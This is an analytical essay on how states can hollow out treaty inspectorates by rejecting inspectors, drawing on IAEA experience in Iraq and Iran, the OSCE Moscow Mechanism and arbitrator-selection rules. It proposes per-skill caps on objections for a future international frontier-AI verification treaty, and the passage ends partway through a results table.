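# Limiting state vetoes over the inspectors of an AI treaty

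## How treaty inspectors are chosen and why states may reject them

Treaty inspectors are people whom an international agreement allows to enter a country and check whether its government follows the agreement's rules. Most of the well-known ones work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors and that the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

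Under both systems, a state may reject an inspector by name, usually without giving a reason. One rejection does little harm, but a state can keep rejecting inspectors, without breaking any rule, until the inspectorate has too few to send there or only unsuitable ones. Iran has used this right to reject experienced IAEA inspectors. Researchers have proposed international verification for advanced AI, as have a number of governments since September 2026. Any treaty that uses human inspectors will need a rule on who may reject which inspectors.

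### What AI inspectors would check

No inspectorate for AI exists. Proposals for one concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and rely on the fact that training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to three kinds of site. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identification numbers with the declared stock, look for tampering, add up the computing power and read logs of the chips' activity. At a chip factory, they would count the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and use that number or the floor area to estimate the factory's maximum output. At an AI company, they would review code and documents and interview staff. Inspectors might be stationed at some sites all year.

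*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty that sets numerical thresholds for these tasks. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total, a threshold some models had already crossed by 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

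States have not yet produced a negotiating text. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed a joint statement on frontier AI. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Britain, France and Japan did sign a looser text on 9 November, along with six other states and nine companies. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate", but does not provide for international inspectors.

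UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). On 25 November, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a much milder proposal, a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the EU objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, have signed neither the September statement nor the November one.

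### From a list of names to a team at the gate

The treaty organisation's permanent staff, called the secretariat, sends each state a list of proposed inspectors with details such as nationality and rank. The state then accepts or objects within a fixed period. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, silence counts as acceptance, while the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for the state's consent. Once accepted, a person is designated, meaning entitled to inspect in that country. The secretariat later chooses the team for each visit from the designated inspectors. The state also issues visas, preferably in advance and for multiple entries, because applying before each trip would warn the state of the visit.

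A state can later object to an inspector it has accepted, which is called de-designation. This tends to harm the inspectorate more than an initial refusal, because by then the inspector may know the country's sites and people. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars a state from removing designated inspectors from an inspection team once the state has been notified of the inspection.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a stricter test for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must approve the inspectors, and the treaty's technical body keeps lists of approved people. The inspected state has 24 hours to open the site, so any dispute over inspectors would have to be settled before an inspection begins. The article on challenge inspections does not provide for a state that approves almost nobody,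 so as written, nothing could override that state's veto.

Besides objecting to particular inspectors, a state can obstruct an inspection in other ways. It can turn a designated team away from a site, which is normally a breach of the treaty, although many agreements let the host cover equipment or close off rooms that have no bearing on the inspection. It can refuse an inspector a visa, which has the same effect as an objection, but a state that has accepted an inspector has usually promised the visa as well. It can also delay the visa, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the delay is deliberate. Finally, a state can let the team in but refuse its equipment. Inspectors who may not connect their own device to a rack of chips can still count the chips, but they must trust the operator's copy of the activity logs. Limits on objections would leave all these methods in place, and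 a state that could object less freely might use them instead.

### Why states want the right

The oldest reason for rejecting inspectors is fear of espionage. An inspector in a sensitive building sees more than the treaty requires, and some governments would want the extra information. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal. Their draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site, and requires challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Neither rule can control what an inspector remembers, so a suspicious government's only remedy is to keep that inspector out.

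Nationality matters for the same reason, but how much depends on who does the inspecting. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral agreements used mutual inspection of this kind 95% of the time. Multilateral agreements used an organisation's own inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. In a two-party treaty, neither side can refuse the other's nationals without ending the inspections, and each accepts them because its rival does too. When an international organisation supplies the inspectors, a state can refuse every citizen of a hostile country and still receive inspectors from elsewhere, so it loses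 much less by refusing.

A state may also doubt that an inspector is impartial, perhaps because the person has publicly accused it of cheating or has worked for a rival's intelligence service. The right to object in such cases has some value for the other parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and a government that could object to the inspectors has one fewer excuse for rejecting their report.

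AI adds a commercial worry. Chemical companies have trade secrets too, but much of what an AI inspector would examine, including code, data and training methods, is itself a trade secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a monitored run would have to open all its training code and data to the technical body's staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors can establish that no forbidden run is under way without learning exactly what the chips are doing. That would help more in a data centre than in a review of training code, because an inspector who can judge whether a method is permitted can usually also see why it works. Many people with that ability will have worked for a competitor of the company they inspect, and might go back to one. A government that objected to such a person would often be acting reasonably, and treaty drafters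 have to take that into account.

### Hollowing out

Hollowing out occurs when a state's objections to inspectors, each of them lawful, together leave an inspectorate unable to do its job in that state. The same inspectorate may still work well in other states. A locked gate or a withheld visa does not count, because neither is an objection to a person. Since the state was entitled to make every objection, the other parties can complain only about the combined effect, not about a breach.

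The loss can take three forms. The examples that follow are invented, and each assumes an inspectorate of 120 people.

In the simplest case, there are too few inspectors. Suppose Country A has 40 declared data centres, and the treaty calls for two visits a year to each. Each visit takes five inspectors one week, and an inspector can spend 20 weeks a year in the field. The 80 visits therefore take 400 inspector-weeks, or 20 inspectors with no other duties. If Country A has accepted only 12 inspectors, they can make 48 of the 80 visits, and 32 are missed.

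A state's rejections can also deprive an inspectorate of a particular skill. Country B accepts 114 of the 120 names, or 95%, but the six it rejects are the only staff who can read training code and activity logs well enough to tell whether a company carried out the run it declared. Full teams still arrive on schedule, count chips, match serial numbers and check seals. But they cannot recognise a doctored log, which Wasil and colleagues list among the likely ways of deceiving a data-centre inspection.

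Country C rejects inspectors by nationality. It turns down all 30 who are citizens of a rival alliance and accepts the other 90, who still have every skill needed. The visits go ahead and may be technically sound, but the governments that most distrust Country C may not believe reports from teams that include none of their own citizens. If the inspectorate's job includes reassuring the other parties, which is most of the point of inspecting, it can no longer do that job. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires both American and Chinese inspectors to sign off on training runs, so a country that kept out all the Americans would be blocking its own runs.

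For an AI treaty, the loss of a skill is the most dangerous of these because a state can cause it with very few objections. Country A had to reject 108 people to cut its inspections by two fifths, and other governments would notice that. Country B rejected six, which looks like ordinary caution. It could also give a respectable reason for each rejection, because people learn to judge frontier training runs by working on them at a handful of competing companies. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Country B was protecting its industry or keeping out inspectors who could judge its training runs.

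Few people could fill such posts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbered in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who put the number of people worth trusting with a very large computing budget at under 150. Inspectors don't need to be able to build a frontier model, so more people than that could qualify, but still far fewer than the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences. Companies that pay several times an inspector's salary are also recruiting the qualified candidates.

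Excluding nationalities would further shrink the pool of possible inspectors. For their estimate, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical papers and announcements. Of these, 544 were listed by the three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot's Kimi team, and 2,164 by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Employers are only a rough guide to citizenship, but if China rejected everyone who had worked for the American companies, it would remove about four fifths of the group without singling out any skill.

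Rejected specialists would be hard to replace, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. The inspection procedures that the OPCW adopted in 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If an inspectorate spent two years training a replacement, the skill it needed might have changed by then.

Technicians can do some of the work, such as matching serial numbers, examining seals and counting lithography machines, and the main AI hardware companies employ roughly a million people from whom to recruit them. The shortage is acute where an inspector has to decide what a training run is likely to produce. A chemical inspector can test for a banned substance, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the inspector has to judge whether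 a capability is dangerous. If a state rejects the person chosen to make that judgment, the secretariat may have nobody else to propose.

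## How objections weakened nuclear inspection in Iraq and Iran

Iraq in the late 1970s and Iran since 2007 both influenced which IAEA inspectors could enter the country, and neither had to break a rule to do it. Both also restricted inspections in other ways, so it takes some care to separate the harm done by their objections to inspectors from the harm done by the other restrictions.

### Iraq: regular visits by two nationalities

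On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The IAEA had inspected the site and found nothing wrong. Twelve days after the bombing, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told US senators why he thought those findings were worth little (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). He said that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq's facilities since 1976, though Iraq had recently approved a French inspector who had not yet visited. Richter attributed this to the right of states to veto inspectors, "a right which they regularly exercise".

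Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reported that Richter had never inspected the reactor. But he was the only American in the IAEA section that handled Iraq, so he was well placed to know who travelled there, and a rebuttal in the hearing's appendix did not dispute the inspectors' nationalities. He did not say how many people Iraq had rejected. The number may have been very small, because an agency that knows a state's preferences can stop proposing people the state would reject.

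The choice of inspectors does not seem to have hidden any missing fuel. Gruemm, the head of safeguards (checks on nuclear material) at the IAEA, published the inspection results later that year. *Safeguards and Tamuz* reports that inspectors recorded about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium when the French fuel arrived in June 1980, less than the 25 kg the IAEA assumes a bomb takes, and accounted for it again in January 1981. In November 1981 a French inspector and a Soviet colleague found the same fuel.

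Other limits mattered more. Inspectors could check only material that Iraq or its suppliers had declared. Richter pointed out that they had no right to examine Iraq's 100 tons of uranium concentrate or the Italian-supplied laboratories that could have helped it produce plutonium. Inspectors needed a visa, gave several weeks' notice and came about three times a year, and no cameras monitored the reactor between visits. The IAEA itself chose to visit this rarely. According to the rebuttal, Iraq's agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of two French-supplied reactors. Gruemm explained that the agency made only two or three visits a year because there was too little fuel on site for a weapon, and that it planned to come every two weeks once more fuel arrived.

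Richter's main fear was that Iraq would make plutonium in the reactor and remove it between visits. Gruemm replied that this would require conspicuous changes to the reactor and a steady supply of French fuel. A Hungarian inspector could have spotted such changes as easily as an American, but he would also have had to be willing to report them. Richter doubted that willingness too, saying an inspector would have to consider how a bad report might affect his own country's relations with Iraq. The rebuttal called collusion "extremely unlikely". Richter's prepared statement gave no example of an inspector who had withheld a finding.

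Inspectors exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Robert Kelley, who took part, writes that the work went far beyond the IAEA's usual job of verifying stocks of nuclear material and required outside specialists (Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). For its first mission that May, the IAEA assembled a 35-member team of its own staff and experts in enrichment and weapons technology lent by governments. Even a more varied group of inspectors would probably have missed the programme in the 1980s, because they would have had no right to look for it.

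David Kay, who led three of the early missions, judged the older inspections more harshly. He thought Baghdad had cleverly manipulated them, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Even if he was right, picking the inspectors was only one of several ways to manipulate an inspection.

The choice of nationalities gave critics a reason to dismiss the IAEA's findings, but it is doubtful how much it influenced Israel. The agency's director-general, Sigvard Eklund, told its board after the attack that Israel had "evidently not felt assured by our findings". But Gruemm quotes an Israeli physicist, Yuval Ne'eman, who thought the safeguards system was sound as long as a state respected it. Ne'eman complained that Iraq could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice, a problem that inspectors from Western countries would not have solved.

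### Iran's first objections, 2007 and 2010

Iran's objections are easier to trace because successive heads of the IAEA complained about them in public. In January 2007, while the Security Council was pressing it to halt uranium enrichment, Iran asked the agency to withdraw 38 inspectors. In 2010 it rejected two more who had recently worked in the country, saying that their reports on its nuclear programme were incorrect. Kyodo News' *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010) reports that Yukiya Amano, then director-general, expressed full confidence in the two inspectors and asked Iran to reconsider its decision on the 38, made more than three and a half years earlier.

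Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, answered that every member state had this right and that Iran had accepted over 150 other inspectors. On those figures, Iran had refused about one inspector in five, which left many to choose from.

The 2010 objection was much smaller but more worrying in one respect, because Iran rejected the two inspectors over what they had written. This gave their colleagues a reason to soften unwelcome reports to keep their own access, though outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did.

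### The specialists removed in September 2023

By 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, meaning that 60% of it was uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel below 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Iran enriched the uranium in plants containing long chains of centrifuges, and these plants were the most sensitive places the IAEA inspected there.

On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at the enrichment plants. He said the decision removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, but did not give exact numbers. He condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented",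 while acknowledging that Iran's safeguards agreement permitted it.

A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed every French and German inspector from the team, which already had no Americans or Britons, according to Dawn (2023). That week, those four countries had led a call at the IAEA for Iran to cooperate, and Dawn described the removals as Iran's response. In October, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave a different reason, saying the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas" (Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

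The United States, Britain, France and Germany all have their own enrichment plants, and therefore engineers who understand them. A state that bars inspectors of those four nationalities also shuts out a good part of the world's enrichment expertise. Iran may have wanted to punish the governments, get rid of the experts, or both, but the effect on the inspections was the same.

### How the IAEA's board responded

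Iran's agreement lets the director-general take repeated refusals to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-country governing body, but the Board was slow to react. It took no action at its November 2023 meeting, Davenport reported, although Grossi called the loss of inspectors a "very serious blow" that week. He said he was discussing their return with Iran.

On 5 June 2024, the Board called on Iran to reinstate the inspectors it had removed almost nine months earlier. The request was one of several in a resolution that dealt mainly with uranium traces at undeclared sites. Eslami refused the next day, writing that Iran's position "will remain as it is". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) gives both dates and reports that Iran made a small concession when Grossi visited Tehran on 14 November 2024, agreeing to consider accepting four more experienced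 inspectors.

A few days later the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared nuclear material and its cooperation with the agency, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The Daily Herald reported that Iran responded by starting up more advanced centrifuges. Iran accepted none of the four inspectors, and Grossi told the Board in March 2025 that he deeply regretted this (IAEA, 2025).

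Grossi's assessment of 31 May 2025 included the removal of experienced inspectors among the ways Iran had obstructed verification. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to meet obligations, above all its duty to explain the uranium traces. Iran's rejection of inspectors was lawful and was not a basis for the finding.

### After the strikes of June 2025

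Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Some inspectors later returned and visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August. By mid-November they had also worked at four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They did not get into any of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material. By then Iran had made all cooperation conditional on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council, so the identity of the inspectors was no longer the issue.

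A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called a response unlikely.

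In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack it, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the most recent quarter. The Associated Press article says Bushehr was the only facility inspected since June 2025, but the IAEA's report of November 2025 also lists visits in Tehran. Murphy quotes a joint statement of 19 November in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, meaning that the agency no longer has an unbroken record of where the material is.

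### How much the rejected inspectors explain

The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium when it lost access to the sites. This is the largest gap in what the agency knows about Iran, and it has little to do with rejected inspectors. When the bombing started, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. It had verified 432.9 kg of that, or 98%, even though Iran had removed the French and German specialists 21 months earlier. If those specialists had still been on the team, they would have left with the other inspectors.

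Other gaps in inspection began before the removals. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access and stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. It also restricted the IAEA's cameras. In the dispute over undeclared sites, which dates from 2019, the IAEA was waiting for explanations that only Iran could give.

The IAEA said in November 2024 that Iran's removal of inspectors "directly and seriously" affected its ability to verify at the enrichment plants, but it did not list any checks it had missed or questions it could not answer. The agency had an interest in stressing the harm, because it wanted the inspectors back. It kept reporting uranium stocks and centrifuge numbers between September 2023 and June 2025, which shows that the routine counting went on. An experienced specialist might also have noticed something odd in how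 a plant was running that a less practiced inspector could miss, but nobody can say whether there was anything to notice.

The removals may do more damage in future. If Iran reopens the bombed plants, inspectors will have to use wreckage and incomplete records to work out what happened to the centrifuges and uranium. Those who knew the plants before the bombing are best equipped to do this, but Iran has barred some of them. The IAEA could borrow experts from governments, as it did for Iraq in 1991, but they would not know the sites as well, and Iran could reject them too.

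### Why counting heads would have missed the damage

Iraq's objections partly weakened inspection by limiting the inspectors' nationalities. The visits took place and all the fuel was accounted for, but the teams came from too narrow a group of countries to convince everyone. Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023 deprived the teams of both a skill and some nationalities. Neither country clearly caused a shortage in the number of inspectors. Iran came closest in 2007, but even then enough others remained for its ambassador to boast about the number.

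If Iran's agreement had barred it from rejecting more than 20 inspectors, the 38 rejections of 2007 would have been prohibited. But that limit would have allowed Iran to remove "several" inspectors in 2023, and so would a requirement to keep at least 100 accepted at all times, as long as Iran's list was still about as long as in 2010. Grossi called the 2023 decision unprecedented, even though Iran had rejected far more people at once in 2007. The 2023 decision was worse because of who the inspectors were.

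Counting rejections or visits would have worked no better in Iraq. The planned visits were going ahead, and there would have been few rejections to count if the IAEA had stopped proposing inspectors whom Iraq was likely to refuse. To protect the inspections in Iran, a rule would have had to specify expertise, for example by requiring Iran to keep accepting a minimum number of inspectors qualified to work in an enrichment plant. An AI treaty would need the same kind of rule for inspectors qualified to assess a training run.

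## Limiting the number of objections

A treaty can limit the number of objections in two ways. A cap sets how many inspectors a state may reject, while a floor sets how many it must have accepted at any time. For an inspectorate of 120 people, a cap of 12 and a floor of 108 both allow 12 rejections, but the two rules have different effects if the staff grows or shrinks. If the secretariat hires 30 more inspectors, the floor lets a state reject 42 people, including all the new ones, while the cap still allows only 12. If 30 inspectors resign instead, the state cannot meet the floor even by accepting everyone who is left.

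A cap on objections also doesn't limit pressure that stops short of a formal refusal, which may be how Iraq restricted its inspectors to two nationalities. Requiring Iraq to accept a minimum number of inspectors could have helped, if the rule had specified which kinds it had to accept.

States with good reasons to object would also prefer a floor on the number of inspectors they must accept. Suppose the secretariat proposes 20 people who once worked for a rival's intelligence service. A cap of 12 objections would force the state to accept eight of them, while a floor would let it refuse all 20 as long as it accepted enough other people.

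### The Moscow Mechanism

The clearest cap in use is in human rights monitoring. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia, the United States and most of Europe. Under its Moscow Mechanism, up to three independent experts report on alleged abuses, usually within two or three weeks. The OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, keeps a standing list of experts. On 14 May 2026, 41 states invoked the mechanism over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children, and Ukraine chose three experts from the list, according to ODIHR's *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026).

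Under the OSCE's *Moscow mechanism* (1991), each state may appoint up to six experts to a list, for terms of three to six years. Any other state then has four weeks to make reservations about no more than two of them. The appointing state has another four weeks to name someone else or confirm its original choice. If it confirms, the expert stays on the list but cannot take part in any procedure concerning the state that made the reservation, unless that state expressly agrees.

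A reservation is therefore a narrow veto. The expert can still work on missions to every other country, and after the four weeks, nobody can make a new reservation until the next appointment. Under a rule like this, Iran could not have removed two inspectors in 2010 for what they had written.

The limit of two applies to each appointing state separately, and there is no overall limit. ODIHR's *List of Experts for the Human Dimension Mechanism* (2024) names 80 experts from 18 states, none of them appointed by Russia. If Russia had made every reservation open to it, it could have barred 35 of them (44%) from missions concerning Russia: two from each of 17 states, and Liechtenstein's only expert. That would still have left 45 experts to fill three places.

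The rule protects a country's experts only if the country appoints at least three. Greece had two on the 2024 list and Liechtenstein had one, so a single state could have excluded both countries' experts from missions concerning it. Either country could have named replacements, but the text leaves unclear whether a state can make a new reservation against a replacement. Appointing more people is a surer defence, since a country with six experts keeps at least four whatever one objecting state does. By January 2025, only 19 of the 57 members had appointed any experts, according to *A New Era for the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (Bílková and Šteinerte, 2025).

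It is hard to say how well the cap would work if states tried to obstruct an inspection. *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* (Benedek, 2025) describes the rule but no case of a state using it, although Benedek wrote or co-wrote three of the mission reports. States that dislike the missions have had the simpler option of refusing to cooperate at all, as Russia and Belarus did. In those cases, a single expert chosen by the states that had asked for the inquiry wrote the report. Bílková and Šteinerte note that such an expert usually cannot visit the country.

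That works for human rights reporting, which can draw on interviews with refugees, satellite images and the work of local organisations. An AI inspector has to be in the building to examine a rack of chips. The Moscow Mechanism also needs only three people at a time, most of them lawyers who can stand in for one another to some degree. An AI inspectorate with dozens of sites would need more people at once, and if only a handful of them could read a training log, those few would be hard to replace.

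### A floor without a number

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors but does not specify that number. Under Part II, paragraph 6 of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectors a state has accepted must be sufficient "to allow for availability and rotation of appropriate numbers".

There is a case for this vagueness, because a country with one chemical plant needs fewer inspectors than a country with 40, and any figure the drafters had chosen in 1993 might have suited neither. But a state can always argue that it has accepted enough. If it has taken 60 people and the director-general wants 80, the paragraph does not provide a way to settle the disagreement. It also does not mention skills, so a state that had accepted plenty of inspectors but none of the best chemists could say that it had complied, although the director-general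 could still take the problem to the governing body under the next paragraph.

An AI treaty could keep the flexibility by tying the floor to each state's workload. Country A, in the earlier example, had 40 data centres that needed the equivalent of 20 full-time inspectors. The treaty might require each state to accept at least twice as many inspectors as its sites need, which would be 40 for Country A. The extra inspectors would cover illness and rotation, and make it harder for the state to predict who was coming. If Country A built another 40 data centres, its floor would rise to 80 without an amendment to the treaty.

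### Why a cap should apply to each skill

An overall limit on objections does little to protect a small group of specialists. Suppose an inspectorate of 120 people includes 15 chip specialists, who can work out what a cluster has been used for from its hardware and records, and every team needs two of them. If no state objects to anyone, the 15 can staff seven teams at once, with one person to spare.

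Even a cap of 12 objections, a tenth of the staff of 120, lets a state severely limit inspections. If it rejects 12 of the 15 chip specialists, the remaining three are enough for only one team. The other 105 inspectors can do little without chip specialists.

If the treaty instead lets a state reject up to one fifth of the inspectors in each skill, the state can turn down three of the 15 chip specialists. That leaves 12, enough for six teams. A state that objected across every skill could reject about 24 people in total, twice as many as under the cap of 12.

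The general calculation is short. Let *n* be the number of inspectors with a certain skill, *k* the number of them that each team needs, and *c* the most that a state may reject from that group. In the worst case, the number of teams left is

(*n* − *c*) ÷ *k*, rounded down.

Under an overall cap, *c* is the whole cap, because the state can aim every objection at the same group (if the cap is larger than the group, *c* equals *n* and no teams are left). Under a cap for each skill, *c* is the permitted share of *n*, rounded down. Drafters would repeat the calculation for every skill a team must have and take the lowest result. If they want to guarantee *T* teams, *c* can be at most *n* − *kT*, so an inspectorate that needs five teams from its 15 chip specialists can lose at most five of them.

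Under a limit of one fifth, Country B in the earlier example could have rejected only one of the six specialists it turned down. Iran would also have had to keep some of the experienced inspectors it removed in 2023, if the agreement had treated them as a separate category.

Someone has to decide what counts as a skill. With a single broad category for technical staff, a state could reject everyone who reads training code and still stay within its one-fifth limit. Very narrow categories cause the opposite problem. One fifth of a group of four, rounded down, is zero, so the state would have to accept all four, whatever it knew about them. Rounding up would let it reject one of the four, which is more than a fifth but seems a reasonable way to avoid that problem. The treaty would also need to say that an objection to someone with two skills counts toward the limit in both groups.

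Listing inspectors by skill would tell states little new. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat must already send states a description of each inspector's qualifications and professional experience along with the name, so any state can identify the specialists.

A cap on objections within each skill does not stop a state from excluding a nationality. If three of the 15 chip specialists are American, a state can use its three objections to exclude all three. The Moscow Mechanism guards against this by counting objections separately for each appointing state, but it relies on those states supplying enough people. If a state could reject only one fifth of each nationality within each skill, its limit for the three Americans would round down to zero and it would have to admit them all, which a government worried about espionage is unlikely to accept. For AI, protecting skills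 seems more urgent than protecting nationalities, because competent inspectors can find a violation even if the state has excluded some nationalities.

### Data centres under two governments

Companies often build data centres abroad, so two governments may have a claim to object to the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the equivalent case, one member's facility on another member's territory, in paragraph 9. The inspectors must be designated for both states, and either state can exclude a person by objecting.

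If an AI treaty copied this rule, a cap that looks safe for one state might not be safe when two states can object. Suppose a data centre is in Country D and Country E controls the company that runs it. With overall caps of 12 each, the two states have 24 objections between them and need only 15 to exclude every chip specialist. They could do this without conspiring, because if Country D has already used its 12 on specialists, Country E can exclude the last three. With skill caps of three each, they can exclude at most six specialists, which leaves nine, enough for four teams. If both reject the same three, 12 are left.

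Securities arbitration in the United States has had the same problem. Investors and brokers help choose the arbitrators, the private judges who decide their disputes, by striking names from a list. They could once strike as many names as they liked, and if too few were left, a computer picked someone at random. *Notice to Members 07-07*, published by FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, announced longer lists and a limit on strikes. Langton (2007), in *SEC approves new NASD Code of Arbitration Procedure*, reported that each party could strike four names from each list and that smaller cases used a list of eight. Two parties who used all their strikes on different people could still empty that list. The SEC approved another increase in list length in 2010, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2010).

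An inspectorate cannot lengthen its list as easily when few people have the necessary skill. It would be easier to give the two governments one allowance of objections to share. For the data centre in Country D, they could then reject three chip specialists between them, leaving at least 12. They would have to agree on how to divide the three objections, and the treaty should probably settle that in advance, for instance by giving the host two. The treaty should also define control, because a company from a third country may be renting the chips. If that company's government could object as well, three separate skill caps would leave only six specialists.

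A cap on objections cannot bind a host country that has not joined the treaty. Paragraph 20 of the chemical annex requires a member state with a facility in such a country to take "all necessary measures" to get its inspectors accepted, and to demonstrate that it did so if it fails. A member that wanted to avoid inspection could build in a friendly country outside the treaty and then report that it had taken those measures. An AI treaty could close this gap by forbidding members to operate large clusters in countries that do not accept inspectors.

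### Experiments on choosing arbitrators

The figures so far assume that states aim their objections to do the most damage. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) tested in a laboratory whether people use vetoes this deliberately. It compared two ways for a pair of opponents to choose an arbitrator.

In arbitration, the usual procedure for limiting objections is called veto-rank. An agency sends both sides the same list, with an odd number of names. Without consulting the other, each side strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. From a list of five, each strikes two and ranks three. The arbitrator is the person with the best combined ranking among those neither side struck, and a lottery settles ties. Since the two sides can strike at most four of the five, at least one name always remains.

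However, a side can sometimes get a better result under veto-rank by misrepresenting its preferences. Suppose that a union prefers the candidates in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the employer in the order B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest, they strike D and E, and a lottery chooses between A and B. If the union strikes B instead of D, A wins outright. The employer has the same reason to strike A. But if both do this, they end up with C, whom both like less than A or B. The economists proved that when both sides choose at the same time and act strategically, no procedure can guarantee both that each side gets at least its middle choice and that no other candidate would have been better for both.

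They therefore proposed a procedure called shortlisting, in which one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three. A coin toss can decide which side goes first.

De Clippel and colleagues tested veto-rank on 70 students at New York University and shortlisting on another 88. Each pair of students chose among five options that paid each player between nothing and $1.00, in steps of 25 cents. The same option could pay the two players different amounts, and both knew what every option was worth to the other. Everyone played 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. The payoffs changed every ten rounds, so each student faced four patterns of agreement and conflict. The table gives the share of honest players under veto-rank and the share of bad results under each procedure. A result was "worse for both" if both players would have earned more from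 another option, and "below the middle" if at least one player got less than the value of their third choice.

| Preferences | Honest players, veto-rank | Worse for both, veto-rank | Worse for both, shortlisting | Below the middle, veto-rank | Below the middle, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
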